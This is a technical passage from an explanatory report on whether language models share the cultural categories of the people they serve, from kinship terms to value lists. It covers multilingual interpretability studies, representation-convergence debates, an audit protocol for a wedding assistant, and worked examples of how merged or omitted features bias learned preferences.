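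Wu and Piper also had GPT-4o label each moral with any of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power. Of the human morals, 35.9% expressed none of the ten, compared with 2.6% of the models' morals. When Gemini did the labelling, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. Both labellers therefore found that human morals fell outside the ten values more often, though the size of the difference depended heavily on the labeller. One German speaker's moral was "Fate takes strange paths", which is hard to fit under security or benevolence. A reader might well prefer a polished sentence about justice, and a system that built its features from such sentences would have no feature for fate.

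### Whose values a model-written list contains

The same problem affects ValuePrism, a large dataset of the values, rights and duties that bear on everyday situations. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) used GPT-4 to write these considerations, then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on them to propose values for new situations and judge how relevant they are. If GPT-4 consistently left something out, Kaleido would have little chance to learn it.

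The creators acknowledge that the dataset may be limited to the values of certain majority groups. To check, they recruited annotators from varied social and demographic backgrounds, who found most of the data high quality and largely agreed with each other. Sorensen's dissertation describes, as part of the same project, a human study of whose values the dataset represents.

High ratings from varied annotators are good evidence that GPT-4's suggestions are reasonable, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete. Suppose GPT-4 lists three considerations for dividing a dead parent's belongings: fairness between siblings, respect for the parent's wishes and the duty to avoid waste. Someone whose family would never divide anything before the fortieth day of mourning could rate all three as relevant and still find the most important consideration missing. If the rating form has no place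 to report what is missing, that person's ratings will count in favour of the list.

Asking people what the model left out would help, but they may find it hard to think of a fourth consideration after reading three sensible ones. An auditor who wants people's own categories has to collect them before showing anyone the model's.

*Value Kaleidoscope* itself calls for a more extensive study of the kinds of values in the dataset. The most direct approach would be to ask people from several groups to write their own considerations for the same situations, and then count how many of each group's considerations appear in GPT-4's list.

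### A short test protocol

Auditors can combine these methods to test a particular system in a few days. Suppose a company wants to use an assistant to help plan weddings for Hindi-speaking and English-speaking families.

The auditor first writes roughly 30 realistic scenes, such as choosing whom to visit first or who should sit near the couple. For each scene, the assistant's language model gets the prompt that the real system uses and lists the features that matter. The auditor then tests any distinction that people make and the model leaves out. The model first gets a description of the distinction and has to name it and write the rule for measuring it. Then it has to pick the right term from close alternatives, such as *tau*, *chacha* and *mama*, with "none of these" as an option. The tasks should stay in this order because every later task gives away part of the answer to an earlier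 one. Each task should also start in a fresh conversation.

| Lists it | Names it when described | Picks it from close options | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | The category is available and the model proposes it |
| no | yes | yes | The category is available but the model doesn't propose it |
| no | no | yes | The model knows the term but has trouble producing it, perhaps because of the script |
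| no | no | no | The model may lack the distinction |

Some scenes should be deliberately vague, as when the user mentions only "my uncle". The auditor records whether the model responds to these by asking a question, offering several possibilities or picking one without comment.

Each scene should appear in both languages, with and without a sentence about the family's background. This separates the effect of language from that of background, which matters because many Hindi-speaking families will type in English. Bilingual speakers should check that the two versions describe the same situation. Because matching exact strings caused problems in the kinship and Italian studies, speakers of each language should decide which answers mean the same thing, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Romanised Hindi should count as the right category in the wrong script.

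The auditor should spend the budget on scenes first, then on wordings, and only then on repetitions. Suppose the quantity of interest is the difference between languages in how often the model mentions the side of the family. With S scenes, W wordings of each scene and R runs of each wording, the standard error is roughly

error = √(σ_scene²/S + σ_wording²/(S × W) + σ_run²/(S × W × R))

where each σ is the amount by which the difference varies from one scene, wording or run to the next. If these are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, then 30 scenes with five wordings and three runs each give an error of about 0.06. Running one wording of one scene 450 times takes just as many responses and gives an error of about 0.36. The temperature should be the one that the real system uses, because a test at 0 may hide answers that users will see.

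For the human comparison, about 30 people from each group should list what matters in each scene before they see any output from the model. The auditor then calculates what share of a group's most salient features the model also lists, and compares this with how well one half of the group predicts the other half. Suppose the model recovers 55% of the English-speaking group's features and 35% of the Hindi-speaking group's, while half of the English speakers recover 60% of the other half's features and half of the Hindi speakers recover 40%. The model then reaches about nine-tenths of the human level in both groups, although its raw scores suggest a bias towards English speakers. The Hindi speakers agree less with each other, and the auditor should find out whether they form subgroups, for example by region or religion, before attributing the gap to the model.

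The auditor should rerun the whole test whenever the company changes its language model. GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.3-70B differed by 48 percentage points on the same kinship prompts.

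## Testing the model's categories by its internal representations

When a model leaves a category out of its answer, you can't tell from the answer whether the model lacks the category or just didn't use it. A wedding assistant that never asks which side of the family an uncle is on may still compute the difference between reading the word "uncle" and writing its reply. Researchers can sometimes check by examining the numbers the model computes along the way, but they need a copy of the model, which rules out GPT-4o and the other closed models in the robot systems. The evidence therefore comes from open models, most of them small and none among the leading models of 2026.

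### Reading a word before the model has finished

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which adds something to them. The largest version of Llama-2, a model that Meta released in 2023, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector h by a vector u for each token t in its vocabulary:

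score of t = u_t · h

A higher score means the token is more likely to come next. The logit lens applies this calculation to the vector from an earlier layer, such as layer 40, to see which tokens score highest there. This is possible because h has the same length at every layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens on Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They gave the model four French words with Chinese translations, then a fifth, *fleur*, to translate. The lens showed nothing sensible in the first half of the layers. Around the middle it showed the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese word replaced it only in the last few layers. The same pattern appeared in all three sizes of Llama-2, and when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

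Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers of Llama-2 represent abstract concepts in a space that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English before processing it. The lens can only output tokens, so it would show a concept that belongs to no language as the nearest word.

The choice of test words matters more here. To make the languages easy to tell apart, Wendler and colleagues used 139 Chinese words, each a single token with a single-token English translation. The experiment therefore covers words like "flower", but it couldn't include a word that takes a phrase to translate, such as one for a mother's brother. A later example in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) suggests that the lean towards English varies even among ordinary words. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence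 about a boat, the lens showed the nouns for water, lake and sun in English first, but not the other parts of speech.

Researchers can also compare the vectors directly. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) gave Llama 3 8B the same 1,000 questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each language in the early layers, moved together into a shared region in the middle layers, and separated again at the end. They then looked for neurons that push vectors towards the shared region. Switching off 1,000 of these neurons, about 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced the extra similarity between sentences with the same meaning.

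This is good evidence for a shared region, but not evidence that the region is English, because Tezuka and Inoue assumed that from earlier work. They also defined the region's centre as the average of the English vectors and the other language's vectors. The Japanese and Korean vectors never fully joined the others.

### Language in every layer

A paper from October 2026 seems to contradict all this. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) conclude that these features are represented "everywhere". They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the vectors that Llama 3.2 1B produced for each sentence. In each of the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. They also used a simple classifier to identify which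 of about 200 languages a sentence was in. It scored between 0.88 and 0.91 in all 16 layers, where 1 is perfect.

The two findings are compatible if a vector can carry a concept and a language at once. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) finds roughly this arrangement in NLLB-200, a translation model:

vector for concept c in language ℓ = overall average + concept part + language part + remainder

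If the language part moves every Hindi word by the same amount in the same direction, a classifier can easily recognise Hindi even though the Hindi words for mother, river and bread have the same arrangement as the English ones. Martins and Dunn accept that their results don't rule out shared concepts. Averaging over a whole sentence also brings in articles and word endings, which differ between languages whatever the sentence is about.

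The remainder is the part of the formula that interests an auditor, because any way of classifying uncles that is specific to one language would have to appear there, mixed with noise. A small remainder for easily translated words is weak evidence about words that are hard to translate. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) likewise concludes that languages inside a model are neither fully independent nor fully entangled, so asking whether the model has one scheme or several is probably the wrong question.

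Martins and Dunn also tested seventy sentences that could be either Spanish or Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". The vectors for these sentences began to move towards Spanish at the fourth layer. Someone auditing a system for Portuguese speakers might therefore have to compare it with Spanish usage as well as English.

### Shared is not the same as English

If the middle layers were shared only because English dominates the training text, the shared region should disappear without English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They broke its internal activity into simpler components and measured how evenly each one responded to the languages, using the same entropy formula PLGA uses to decide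 whether to ask a question. They rescaled the result so that 0 means a component responds to only one language and 1 means it responds equally to all. In a model with five languages, a component with 80% of its responses in English and 5% in each of the others would score 0.48.

The scores were low in the early layers, highest in layers 5 and 6 of 12, and lower again towards the end. Models trained on up to 90% English showed the same pattern. Shared representations in the middle layers therefore don't require English, though a large share of English may still skew them. Martins and Dunn cite work on a Chinese version of Llama in which the middle layers leaned towards Chinese.

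Activation patching, in which researchers change the model's vectors and see what it then writes, gives stronger evidence. In an example from *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026), EuroLLM-1.7B has to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers overwrite its vectors with an average taken from translations of "mill" between other languages, such as Polish and Russian. If the model now writes *moulin*, the French for "mill", the average must contain the concept in a form the model can use to write French. The patching usually worked about as well as asking for "mill" directly, even when the average included no English. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that averaging over languages improved a model's translations.

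Körner and colleagues checked the outputs by hand and found that some of the apparent improvement came from the model choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word. Without patching, EuroLLM translated the Spanish *mañana* as "morning", and with patching as "tomorrow". The French *avocat* changed from "avocado" to "attorney". Averaging across languages keeps the sense that most of them share and loses a second meaning that only one has. It would presumably also blur distinctions that only one language makes. Averaging the Hindi *mama* (mother's brother) with the English "uncle" and the French *oncle* would tend to lose the information that the uncle is on the mother's side. When patching went wrong, the model gave a term that was too general, such as "drink" for "liquor", more often than one that was too specific.

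High similarity between translated words can reflect a structure that speakers of both languages share, or it can mean that the model has lost a distinction that English doesn't make. Suppose an auditor finds that *chacha* (father's younger brother) and *mama* (mother's brother) each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to "uncle", where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity between *chacha* and *mama* could then be anything from 0.62, which would mean that the model separates them clearly, to 1, which would mean that it has merged them. A test that only compares words with their translations would give the same high score in both cases.

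The auditor should therefore measure distances within Hindi too. The auditor could then train a classifier on the middle-layer vectors of Hindi sentences to distinguish the two sides of the family. Since a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, the auditor should also swap the vectors for *chacha* and *mama* and see whether the model plans different visits.

### Adding a language and watching English move

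None of these studies shows whether learning Hindi changes what a model does with English words. Comparing existing models won't settle this, because they differ in size, data and much else. For *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models with the same design and 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, while others also learned one other language: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. Much of the training text was suitable for children, such as storybooks and film subtitles.

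The researchers then looked at 1,000 English concepts, such as "wedding dress", on 50 contrasts, such as red and white or sacred and secular. In each model, a contrast is the direction û from the vector of one word to the vector of the other, and a concept's position on it is x · û, where x is the concept's own vector. For each contrast, the disagreement between models A and B is

D = average over the 1,000 concepts of |position in A − position in B|

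Two English-only models also disagree if they start training from different random numbers. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore subtracted the average disagreement between such models, so any value above zero is disagreement beyond that average.

A fair comparison is hard to arrange, because a bilingual model must either see less English than its partner or train for longer. The researchers did it both ways, and repeated each with the same English documents and with different ones:

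| What the two models have in common | English-only model | Bilingual model | English documents | Disagreement from random start | Extra with a second language (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | same | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | 1,500 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | different | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | same | 3.20 | 0.53 |
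| Total training | 3,000 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | different | 3.20 | 0.32 |

The extra was positive for all eight languages in all four comparisons. On average it was largest in the middle layers, even after the researchers rescaled the vectors to equal length. It was already present at the first checkpoint, after 500 steps. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on which language the model had learned.

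The effect is small compared with the differences that arise by chance. An English-only and a bilingual model disagree 7% to 17% more than two English-only models do. Another measure compares each concept's 25 nearest neighbours in the two models, on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different). The difference is 0.787 between an English-only and a bilingual model, and 0.772 between two English-only models.

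The 32 positive results out of 32 are also less decisive than they sound. The estimate of chance disagreement comes from only three pairs of English-only models at each length of training, and every comparison at that length subtracts the same estimate. If that estimate is too low, all of those results are too high. For the shorter training, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.18, which is larger than the 0.16 in the first row.

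Longer training alone might also account for some of the extra disagreement in the first two rows. Disagreement grows with training, from 2.26 to 3.20, and these rows compare a model trained for 3,000 steps with one trained for 1,500, then subtract the disagreement between two models trained for 1,500. In the last two rows, both models had equally long training, but the bilingual one had half as much English. Comparing an English-only model trained for 1,500 steps with another trained for 3,000 would show how much of the difference is unrelated to the second language.

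Mukherjee and colleagues draw their main lesson from a different part of the design. Separately trained models use their dimensions in arbitrary ways, so the researchers first found the rotation that best matched the two models' vectors for 3,000 common English words. The remaining 1,000 concepts still disagreed, and they conclude that agreement on familiar words doesn't guarantee agreement on new ones. That may well be true, but the rotation can't affect their main measure. Each contrast runs between two words in the same model, so rotating the model rotates the contrast along with the concepts, and every position stays where it was:

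(xW) · (ûW) = x · û for any rotation W

This is why the average extra disagreement was exactly 0.386 whichever vectors they used to find the rotation. The study does compare how concepts relate to one another inside each model, but the fact that the difference remained after rotation adds no evidence for it. A looser alignment, which can stretch the space as well as rotate it, changed the figure to 0.580.

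### What the body parts show

The 1,000 concepts came from areas where cultures differ, including family, religion, food and festivals. As a control, Mukherjee and colleagues ran the same test on 100 ordinary physical terms, including parts of the body. The physical terms moved more than the cultural concepts (0.483 compared with 0.386), but they should have moved less if the second language had mainly changed the cultural concepts. They therefore describe the effect as a general change in representation, not a specifically cultural one. They suggest it may come from differences in word meaning or in which words occur together, or from two languages competing for the same parameters.

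A shift in position also does not by itself show that the model has moved towards the concepts of the people who speak the added language. With 1,000 concepts on 50 contrasts, there are 50,000 positions, and many of them will move in a direction that somebody can explain afterwards. For example, if adding Chinese moved "wedding dress" towards red, somebody could point out that red is the traditional colour for Chinese brides.

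Showing a shift towards a community's concepts would take data from people. Researchers could ask Chinese and English speakers to place the same concepts on the same contrasts, and then correlate two sets of differences:

(bilingual model − English-only model) with (Chinese speakers − English speakers)

The correlation should be positive, and higher for the model that learned Chinese than for those that learned Dutch or Persian. Even then, the auditor would have to check whether the shift affects anything the model writes. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't measure outputs and trained only one version of each bilingual model. They also say their results don't show how larger models behave.

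### Finding words with no counterpart

Internal vectors can also help an auditor decide where to look. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, searched for words in one language that have no one-word translation in another. They used models trained only on Korean and English, put each emotion adjective into the sentence "I am X" or its Korean equivalent, and found the most similar word in the other language. A word with no one-word translation should be less similar to its closest match than a word that has one.

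This was true in 94% of the 4,000 set-ups they tried from Korean to English, and in 97% from English to Korean. A classifier that combined several of them flagged 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones. One of the two it missed was "lovesick". It also raised a fair number of false alarms. A randomly chosen gap word scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary word 81% of the time for Korean and 76% for English. This is good enough for drawing up a shortlist for bilingual speakers to check, as Jung and colleagues recommend.

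The method is designed to find missing words, but auditors usually worry more about merged ones. Jung and colleagues excluded any word with more than one translation in the other language because it would have complicated the scoring. That rule would have removed "uncle" if they had studied words for relatives. They also took their vectors from the first layer or the last few, so the results can't show whether the distinctions are preserved in the shared middle layers. The success with gap words is evidence against the idea that models represent every foreign word as the nearest English one, but Korean was one of these models' two main languages. A mostly English model may not represent Hindi words as distinctly.

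### Whose judgements count as human

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared models with "humans" rather than comparing languages. For each of more than 40 open models, they took the vectors the model produces for 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", and grouped them into as many clusters as there were human categories. Agreement between the clusters and the categories averaged about 0.55 in each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60, better than many models a hundred times its size.

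The models did much worse at capturing how typical an item is of its category. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a bat. Shani and colleagues checked whether items that people rated as more typical had vectors closer to the vector for the category's name. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. This matters for a robot with the feature "electronics", which has to decide whether a musical birthday card counts. But closeness to the category's name is a crude measure of typicality, and a model might do better if asked directly.

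The human standard comes from three well-known psychology papers, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). The researchers chose both the items and the categories, which have English names such as "furniture", "fruit" and "clothing". A model that agrees with this standard therefore matches one set of English categories from the 1970s, which can't show that it divides things as people in general do. A model that sorted seats into hard and padded, as Chinese names do, would score lower.

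Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people, who keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful. But the comparison favours the models. The study's measure of efficiency adds the complexity of a set of categories to the average squared distance between each item and the centre of its category, measured in the model's own vectors. The sorting program works by making those distances small. People didn't choose their categories to be compact in the vectors of Llama or Gemma, so the human categories would be at a disadvantage even if they were perfectly efficient for people.

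### The case for convergence

If languages share a middle region even without English, the reason may be that they all describe the same world. Everyone has parents, gets hungry and drops things, and any good description of such a world may have to make many of the same distinctions. On this view, a model's categories are mostly neither English nor American, and the question of whose categories it uses will become less of a problem as models improve.

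The best evidence for this comes from models trained on different languages. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used three versions of BERT, each trained only on English, Chinese or French. They gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language. Because they compared vectors from different models directly, they first found the rotation that best matched the vectors for half of the sentences. On the other half, the vectors still correlated across languages, by up to 0.154 more than those of untrained models. The agreement is far from perfect, but English can't have caused it between the Chinese and French models.

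The researchers also had brain scans of 112 people who had listened to the book in their native language. They worked out a formula for predicting an English speaker's brain activity from the English model's vectors. The formula also predicted the brain activity of Chinese and French speakers hearing the same sentences, in nearly the same parts of the brain.

Zada and colleagues point out that they used a single children's book, professionally translated to keep its meaning the same. Brain activity that distinguishes the fox from the desert can match across languages even if the listeners would disagree about which relatives to invite to a wedding.

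Two hypotheses generalise the idea. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that models converge on the same statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever their design or training data. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, also concerns the world itself. It holds that most details of an object make no difference to anything far away, so a short summary is enough to predict the object's effects. For example, a person can predict that spilled coffee will ruin a laptop without tracking every atom in it. Many kinds of mind should therefore arrive at roughly the same summaries.

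Whether models converge in this way is disputed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the usual measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure how much similarity arises by chance. After the correction, convergence in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items are near neighbours, but not in how far apart those items are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the correction may have removed the overall trend because of how it handles the choice of layers.

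*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus about what the models are converging on, which is the question that matters for value learning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on whatever structure generates their observations. If most of those observations are web pages in English, models from different companies could have very similar representations because they were trained on much the same text.

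### What convergence would predict about features

Researchers can test the hypotheses by comparing the features that different models propose. If the hypotheses are right, models from different companies, or with different main languages, should propose increasingly similar features as they improve. Agreement should be highest for features with many physical consequences, such as "hot", "fragile" and "electronic", and lowest for those that depend on custom or personal history. If Gröger and colleagues are right that models converge only on which things are most similar to each other, models should agree that a phone is the next thing to protect after a laptop, but disagree about whether the category extends to a kettle.

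Some of the evidence from outputs fits the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis would predict a feature like "electronics", since spilled coffee damages laptops and phones for the same reason. People who named containers differently also sorted them similarly. The evidence from rubrics fits less well, because models disagreed about which criteria matter, and newer models' own rubrics were still far less useful than the experts'.

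Even if models' internal representations converged completely, not every model would propose the right feature. A model can distinguish *chacha* from *mama* internally and still list only "uncle". Convergence also would not help the laptop's owner, because nothing about the bowl shows that her father carved it.

An auditor could test the predictions on the wedding assistant by giving the same scenes to successive generations of models from several companies. If the predictions are right, the models' lists of features should become more like one another and more like the lists that Hindi-speaking and English-speaking families write. If the models' lists only become more like one another, the models are converging on something other than those families' categories.

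## Calculating how a wrong category distorts inferred preferences

A wedding assistant may have one feature for all uncles when the family it serves distinguishes several kinds. This mismatch may not change what the assistant recommends, or it may permanently reverse a recommendation. The effect depends on how much the family cares about the distinction and on which choices the assistant learned from, and an auditor can calculate it for simple reward models.

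### When a different feature list does no harm

A person and a model can use different features and still express the same preferences. Suppose an assistant counts family events on the father's side (x_f) and on the mother's side (x_m). The user thinks instead about the total number of family events and about how far the father's side is ahead. If she gives each of these a weight of 1, her reward is

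1 × (x_f + x_m) + 1 × (x_f − x_m) = 2x_f + 0x_m

The assistant can therefore represent her preferences exactly, with weights of 2 and 0. This works whenever each of the person's features is a linear combination of the model's features (a sum of them, each multiplied by a fixed number), even if the two lists use different names.

When there are only a few ratings, the feature lists can still lead to different guesses. Suppose the user treats her six uncles alike, but the assistant has a separate weight for each. Every weight starts at zero with a variance of 1, and she rates one uncle's party at 1, with a noise variance of 1. Bayes' rule moves that uncle's weight to 0.5 and leaves the other five at zero. An assistant with a single "uncle" feature would have moved to 0.5 for all six. With enough ratings of every uncle, the two assistants' estimates would converge, but until then the prior favours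 preferences that are simple to express in the model's features.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how much a learner's choices depend on whether it judges similarity as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People judged how similar the actions were and rated them for morality, and later for ten values including fairness and honesty. Simple learners then chose actions, received the human ratings as feedback, and used similarity to predict the ratings of other actions. The similarities came from 16 embedding models and several OpenAI models up to GPT-4o. Learners whose similarities were closer to people's chose better actions and fewer bad ones, both among the 25 actions they could learn from and among 25 new ones.

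The advantage on new actions disappeared for one rating, how difficult an action is, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. In simulations, similarities that were too far from the right ones were worse than using none. The theory also predicts that errors about how new actions resemble familiar ones hurt more than errors about how familiar ones resemble each other, and categories are used mainly to relate new actions to familiar ones. All the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and Wynn and colleagues leave cultural differences to future work.

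### One weight for two uncles

Unlike splitting a category, merging two categories can't be undone by any combination of the model's features. Suppose a calendar assistant learns how a user chooses between clashing invitations. She values an event hosted by her father's elder brother at 2, one hosted by her mother's brother at 0 and one hosted by a friend at 1. Many languages have different words for the two uncles, but the assistant has only the feature "uncle" for both.

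By the noisy-choice formula, she picks the elder brother over the friend with a probability of 0.731 and the mother's brother over the friend with a probability of 0.269. If 80% of the clashes between an uncle and a friend involve the elder brother, then

P(uncle over friend) = 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.639

With the friend's weight held at 1, the fitted weight for "uncle" is the one that reproduces this probability:

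θ_uncle = 1 + ln(0.639 / 0.361) = 1.57

The assistant now puts every uncle before the friend, which is wrong for the mother's brother. If 80% of the clashes involve the mother's brother instead, the probability is 0.361 and the weight is 0.43. The assistant then puts the friend before every uncle, which is wrong for the elder brother. Two users with the same preferences can therefore get opposite recommendations because different relatives gave more parties.

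More data don't fix this, because even a million choices only bring the estimate closer to 1.57. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a similar situation, in which simulated people choose by accurate features and the learner fits distorted ones. Once there are enough data to make the sampling error small, most of the remaining error is bias from the distorted features.

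The error is also hard to notice. A common measure of fit is log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the option the person picked. Lower is better, and guessing at random scores 0.693. The merged feature scores 0.654, while two separate uncle features would score 0.582. The merged model's results don't show that 0.582 was possible. Its predictions match the observed 64%, and the user seems a little indecisive. Someone who valued every uncle's event at 2 but had a rationality number β of 0.57 would produce the same 64%.

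A third kind of invitation can, in principle, expose the problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a single score per option can reproduce people's choices only if the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), add up around every loop of comparisons. Suppose the user values a colleague's event at 0. The log-odds are 0.57 for an uncle over the friend and 1 for the friend over the colleague, so a single score per option would require 1.57 for an uncle over the colleague. They are actually 1.42, so she picks the uncle 80.5% of the time instead of 82.8%. The auditor would need about 2,700 choices for each of the three pairs to detect this gap at two standard errors.

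Xing found inconsistencies of this sort, larger than sampling noise would explain, in people's votes between chatbots on Chatbot Arena. Xing attributes them to voters noticing some differences more easily than others. But the votes came from many people, and differences in what they value could produce the same pattern, so the test doesn't identify what is missing.

### How much a merged category can cost

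The damage depends on the person's values as well as on the category. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, capture this with a quantity they call teaching risk. Let A be the rule that turns the person's features into the learner's, and w the person's weights. Then

teaching risk = the largest value of w·v, over all changes v with Av = 0 and length 1

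The teaching risk is the most the person could care about a change, scaled to length 1, that leaves the learner's features the same. For the calendar assistant, the only such change swaps one uncle's event for the other's, which gives v = (1, −1, 0)/√2. With weights of 2, 0 and 1, the teaching risk is 2/√2, or about 1.41. (Haug and colleagues scale the weights to length 1 too, which would make it 0.63.) If the user valued the two uncles equally, the risk would be zero despite the merged category. It is also zero when her features are linear combinations of the model's, because any change she cares about shows up in the model's features.

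Teaching risk limits how much the person can lose when a learner copies their behaviour as far as its features allow:

loss ≤ teaching risk × length of the difference in the person's features

Suppose the user would go to eight of the elder brother's events and two of the mother's brother's in a year, and the assistant plans two and eight. Both add up to ten uncle events, so the assistant matches her perfectly on its own features. The difference is (6, −6, 0), which has a length of 8.49, so the limit on her loss is 1.41 × 8.49 = 12 points. She actually loses 6 × 2 = 12 points, which equals the limit.

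### Why the fitted weight is not an average

The fitted weight of 1.57 is close to 1.6, the average value of the uncle events, but merged features don't always receive the average. Suppose the elder brother's events are worth 10 to the user and make up only 20% of the clashes. An uncle's event is then worth 2 on average, twice as much as a friend's. But the probability of picking the uncle is 0.2 × 0.9999 + 0.8 × 0.269 = 0.415, which gives a weight of 0.66, so the assistant puts the friend first. Someone who prefers an option by nine points picks it only slightly more often than someone who prefers it by three, so choices carry little information about how strong a very strong preference is.

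Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that influences people's choices but isn't an input to the model, such as which uncle is giving the party. When every pair of options is equally likely to come up, the standard method ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another option. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average value, which no method can always recover from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

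Their main example concerns a difference between users rather than between uncles. A chatbot for college applicants asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The model treats "information about the Pell Grant" as one category, although this information is a small nuisance to most users and vital to a few. Asking users how much they value each option would recover the average value, but a chatbot that knew only the average would still have to treat both groups alike.

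The Borda count can put the wrong option first even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People pick A over B and A over C 52.5% of the time each, and B over C 62.2% of the time. A wins an average of 52.5% of its comparisons and B wins 54.9%, so the fitted scores put B first. Xing gives an example of this kind, which can arise when A's advantages are hard to notice and B's advantage over C is obvious. A model's categories can make a difference hard to notice. If the assistant describes an invitation as "your uncle's lunch", the user may not realise which uncle it means, and then the category distorts both her choices and the interpretation of those choices.

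### Bias from a missing feature

Leaving a feature out can also distort the weights of the features that remain. Suppose a person's ratings follow

y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + noise

but the learner has only x₁. Fitting a straight line by least squares gives a weight of Cov(x₁, y)/Var(x₁). Substituting the formula for y, and assuming that the noise is unrelated to x₁, gives

θ̂₁ = θ₁ + θ₂ × Cov(x₁, x₂)/Var(x₁)

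The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero if the person doesn't care about the missing feature or if that feature is uncorrelated with x₁.

Take the owner of the laptop and the wooden bowl, and suppose that she rates each trip the robot makes. Let x₁ be the number of seconds near electronics and x₂ the number of seconds near her father's presents. She cares only about the presents, so θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = −0.5. The times near the laptop, phone and bowl vary independently, with variances of 4, 1 and 1. The laptop belongs to both categories, so the covariance is 4, and the variance of x₁ is 4 + 1 = 5. The robot's estimate is

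θ̂₁ = 0 + (−0.5) × 4/5 = −0.4

The robot has inferred that she strongly dislikes coffee near electronics, although she doesn't care about electronics as such. The error does limited damage on this desk because most of the variation in time near electronics comes from the laptop. The single feature accounts for 64% of the variation in her ratings that isn't noise.

Then she takes the robot to her office, where every device belongs to her employer and the only present is the bowl, so the two features are no longer correlated. The robot deducts 1.6 points for spending four seconds near the office computers, which don't matter to her, and nothing for spending four seconds over the bowl, when it should deduct 2. This error didn't show up at home, where the robot's predictions were good.

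The bias can also reverse the sign of an estimated preference. Suppose chatbot users like advice about sustainability (θ₁ = 0.3) but dislike off-topic advice (θ₂ = −1), and each unit of sustainability brings 0.8 units of off-topic content. A learner without a feature for off-topic content estimates the weight on sustainability as 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which wrongly implies that users dislike sustainability. A similar bias may explain the misleading "sustainability" label that Movva and colleagues found.

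The formula is exact for ratings. With choices, omitting a feature distorts the inferred weights even if it is uncorrelated with the other features. Suppose two options differ by one unit of a feature with a weight of 1, while a missing feature adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. The person picks the first option with a probability of (0.953 + 0.269)/2 = 0.61, so the inferred weight is 0.45 instead of 1.

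Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested what happens to a reward model for text when a correlation breaks. They simulated choices that depended one quarter on how truthful an answer was and three quarters on how well it followed instructions. They then trained reward models on data in which the two qualities had different correlations, and tested them on similar data and on data where the correlation was negative:

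| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
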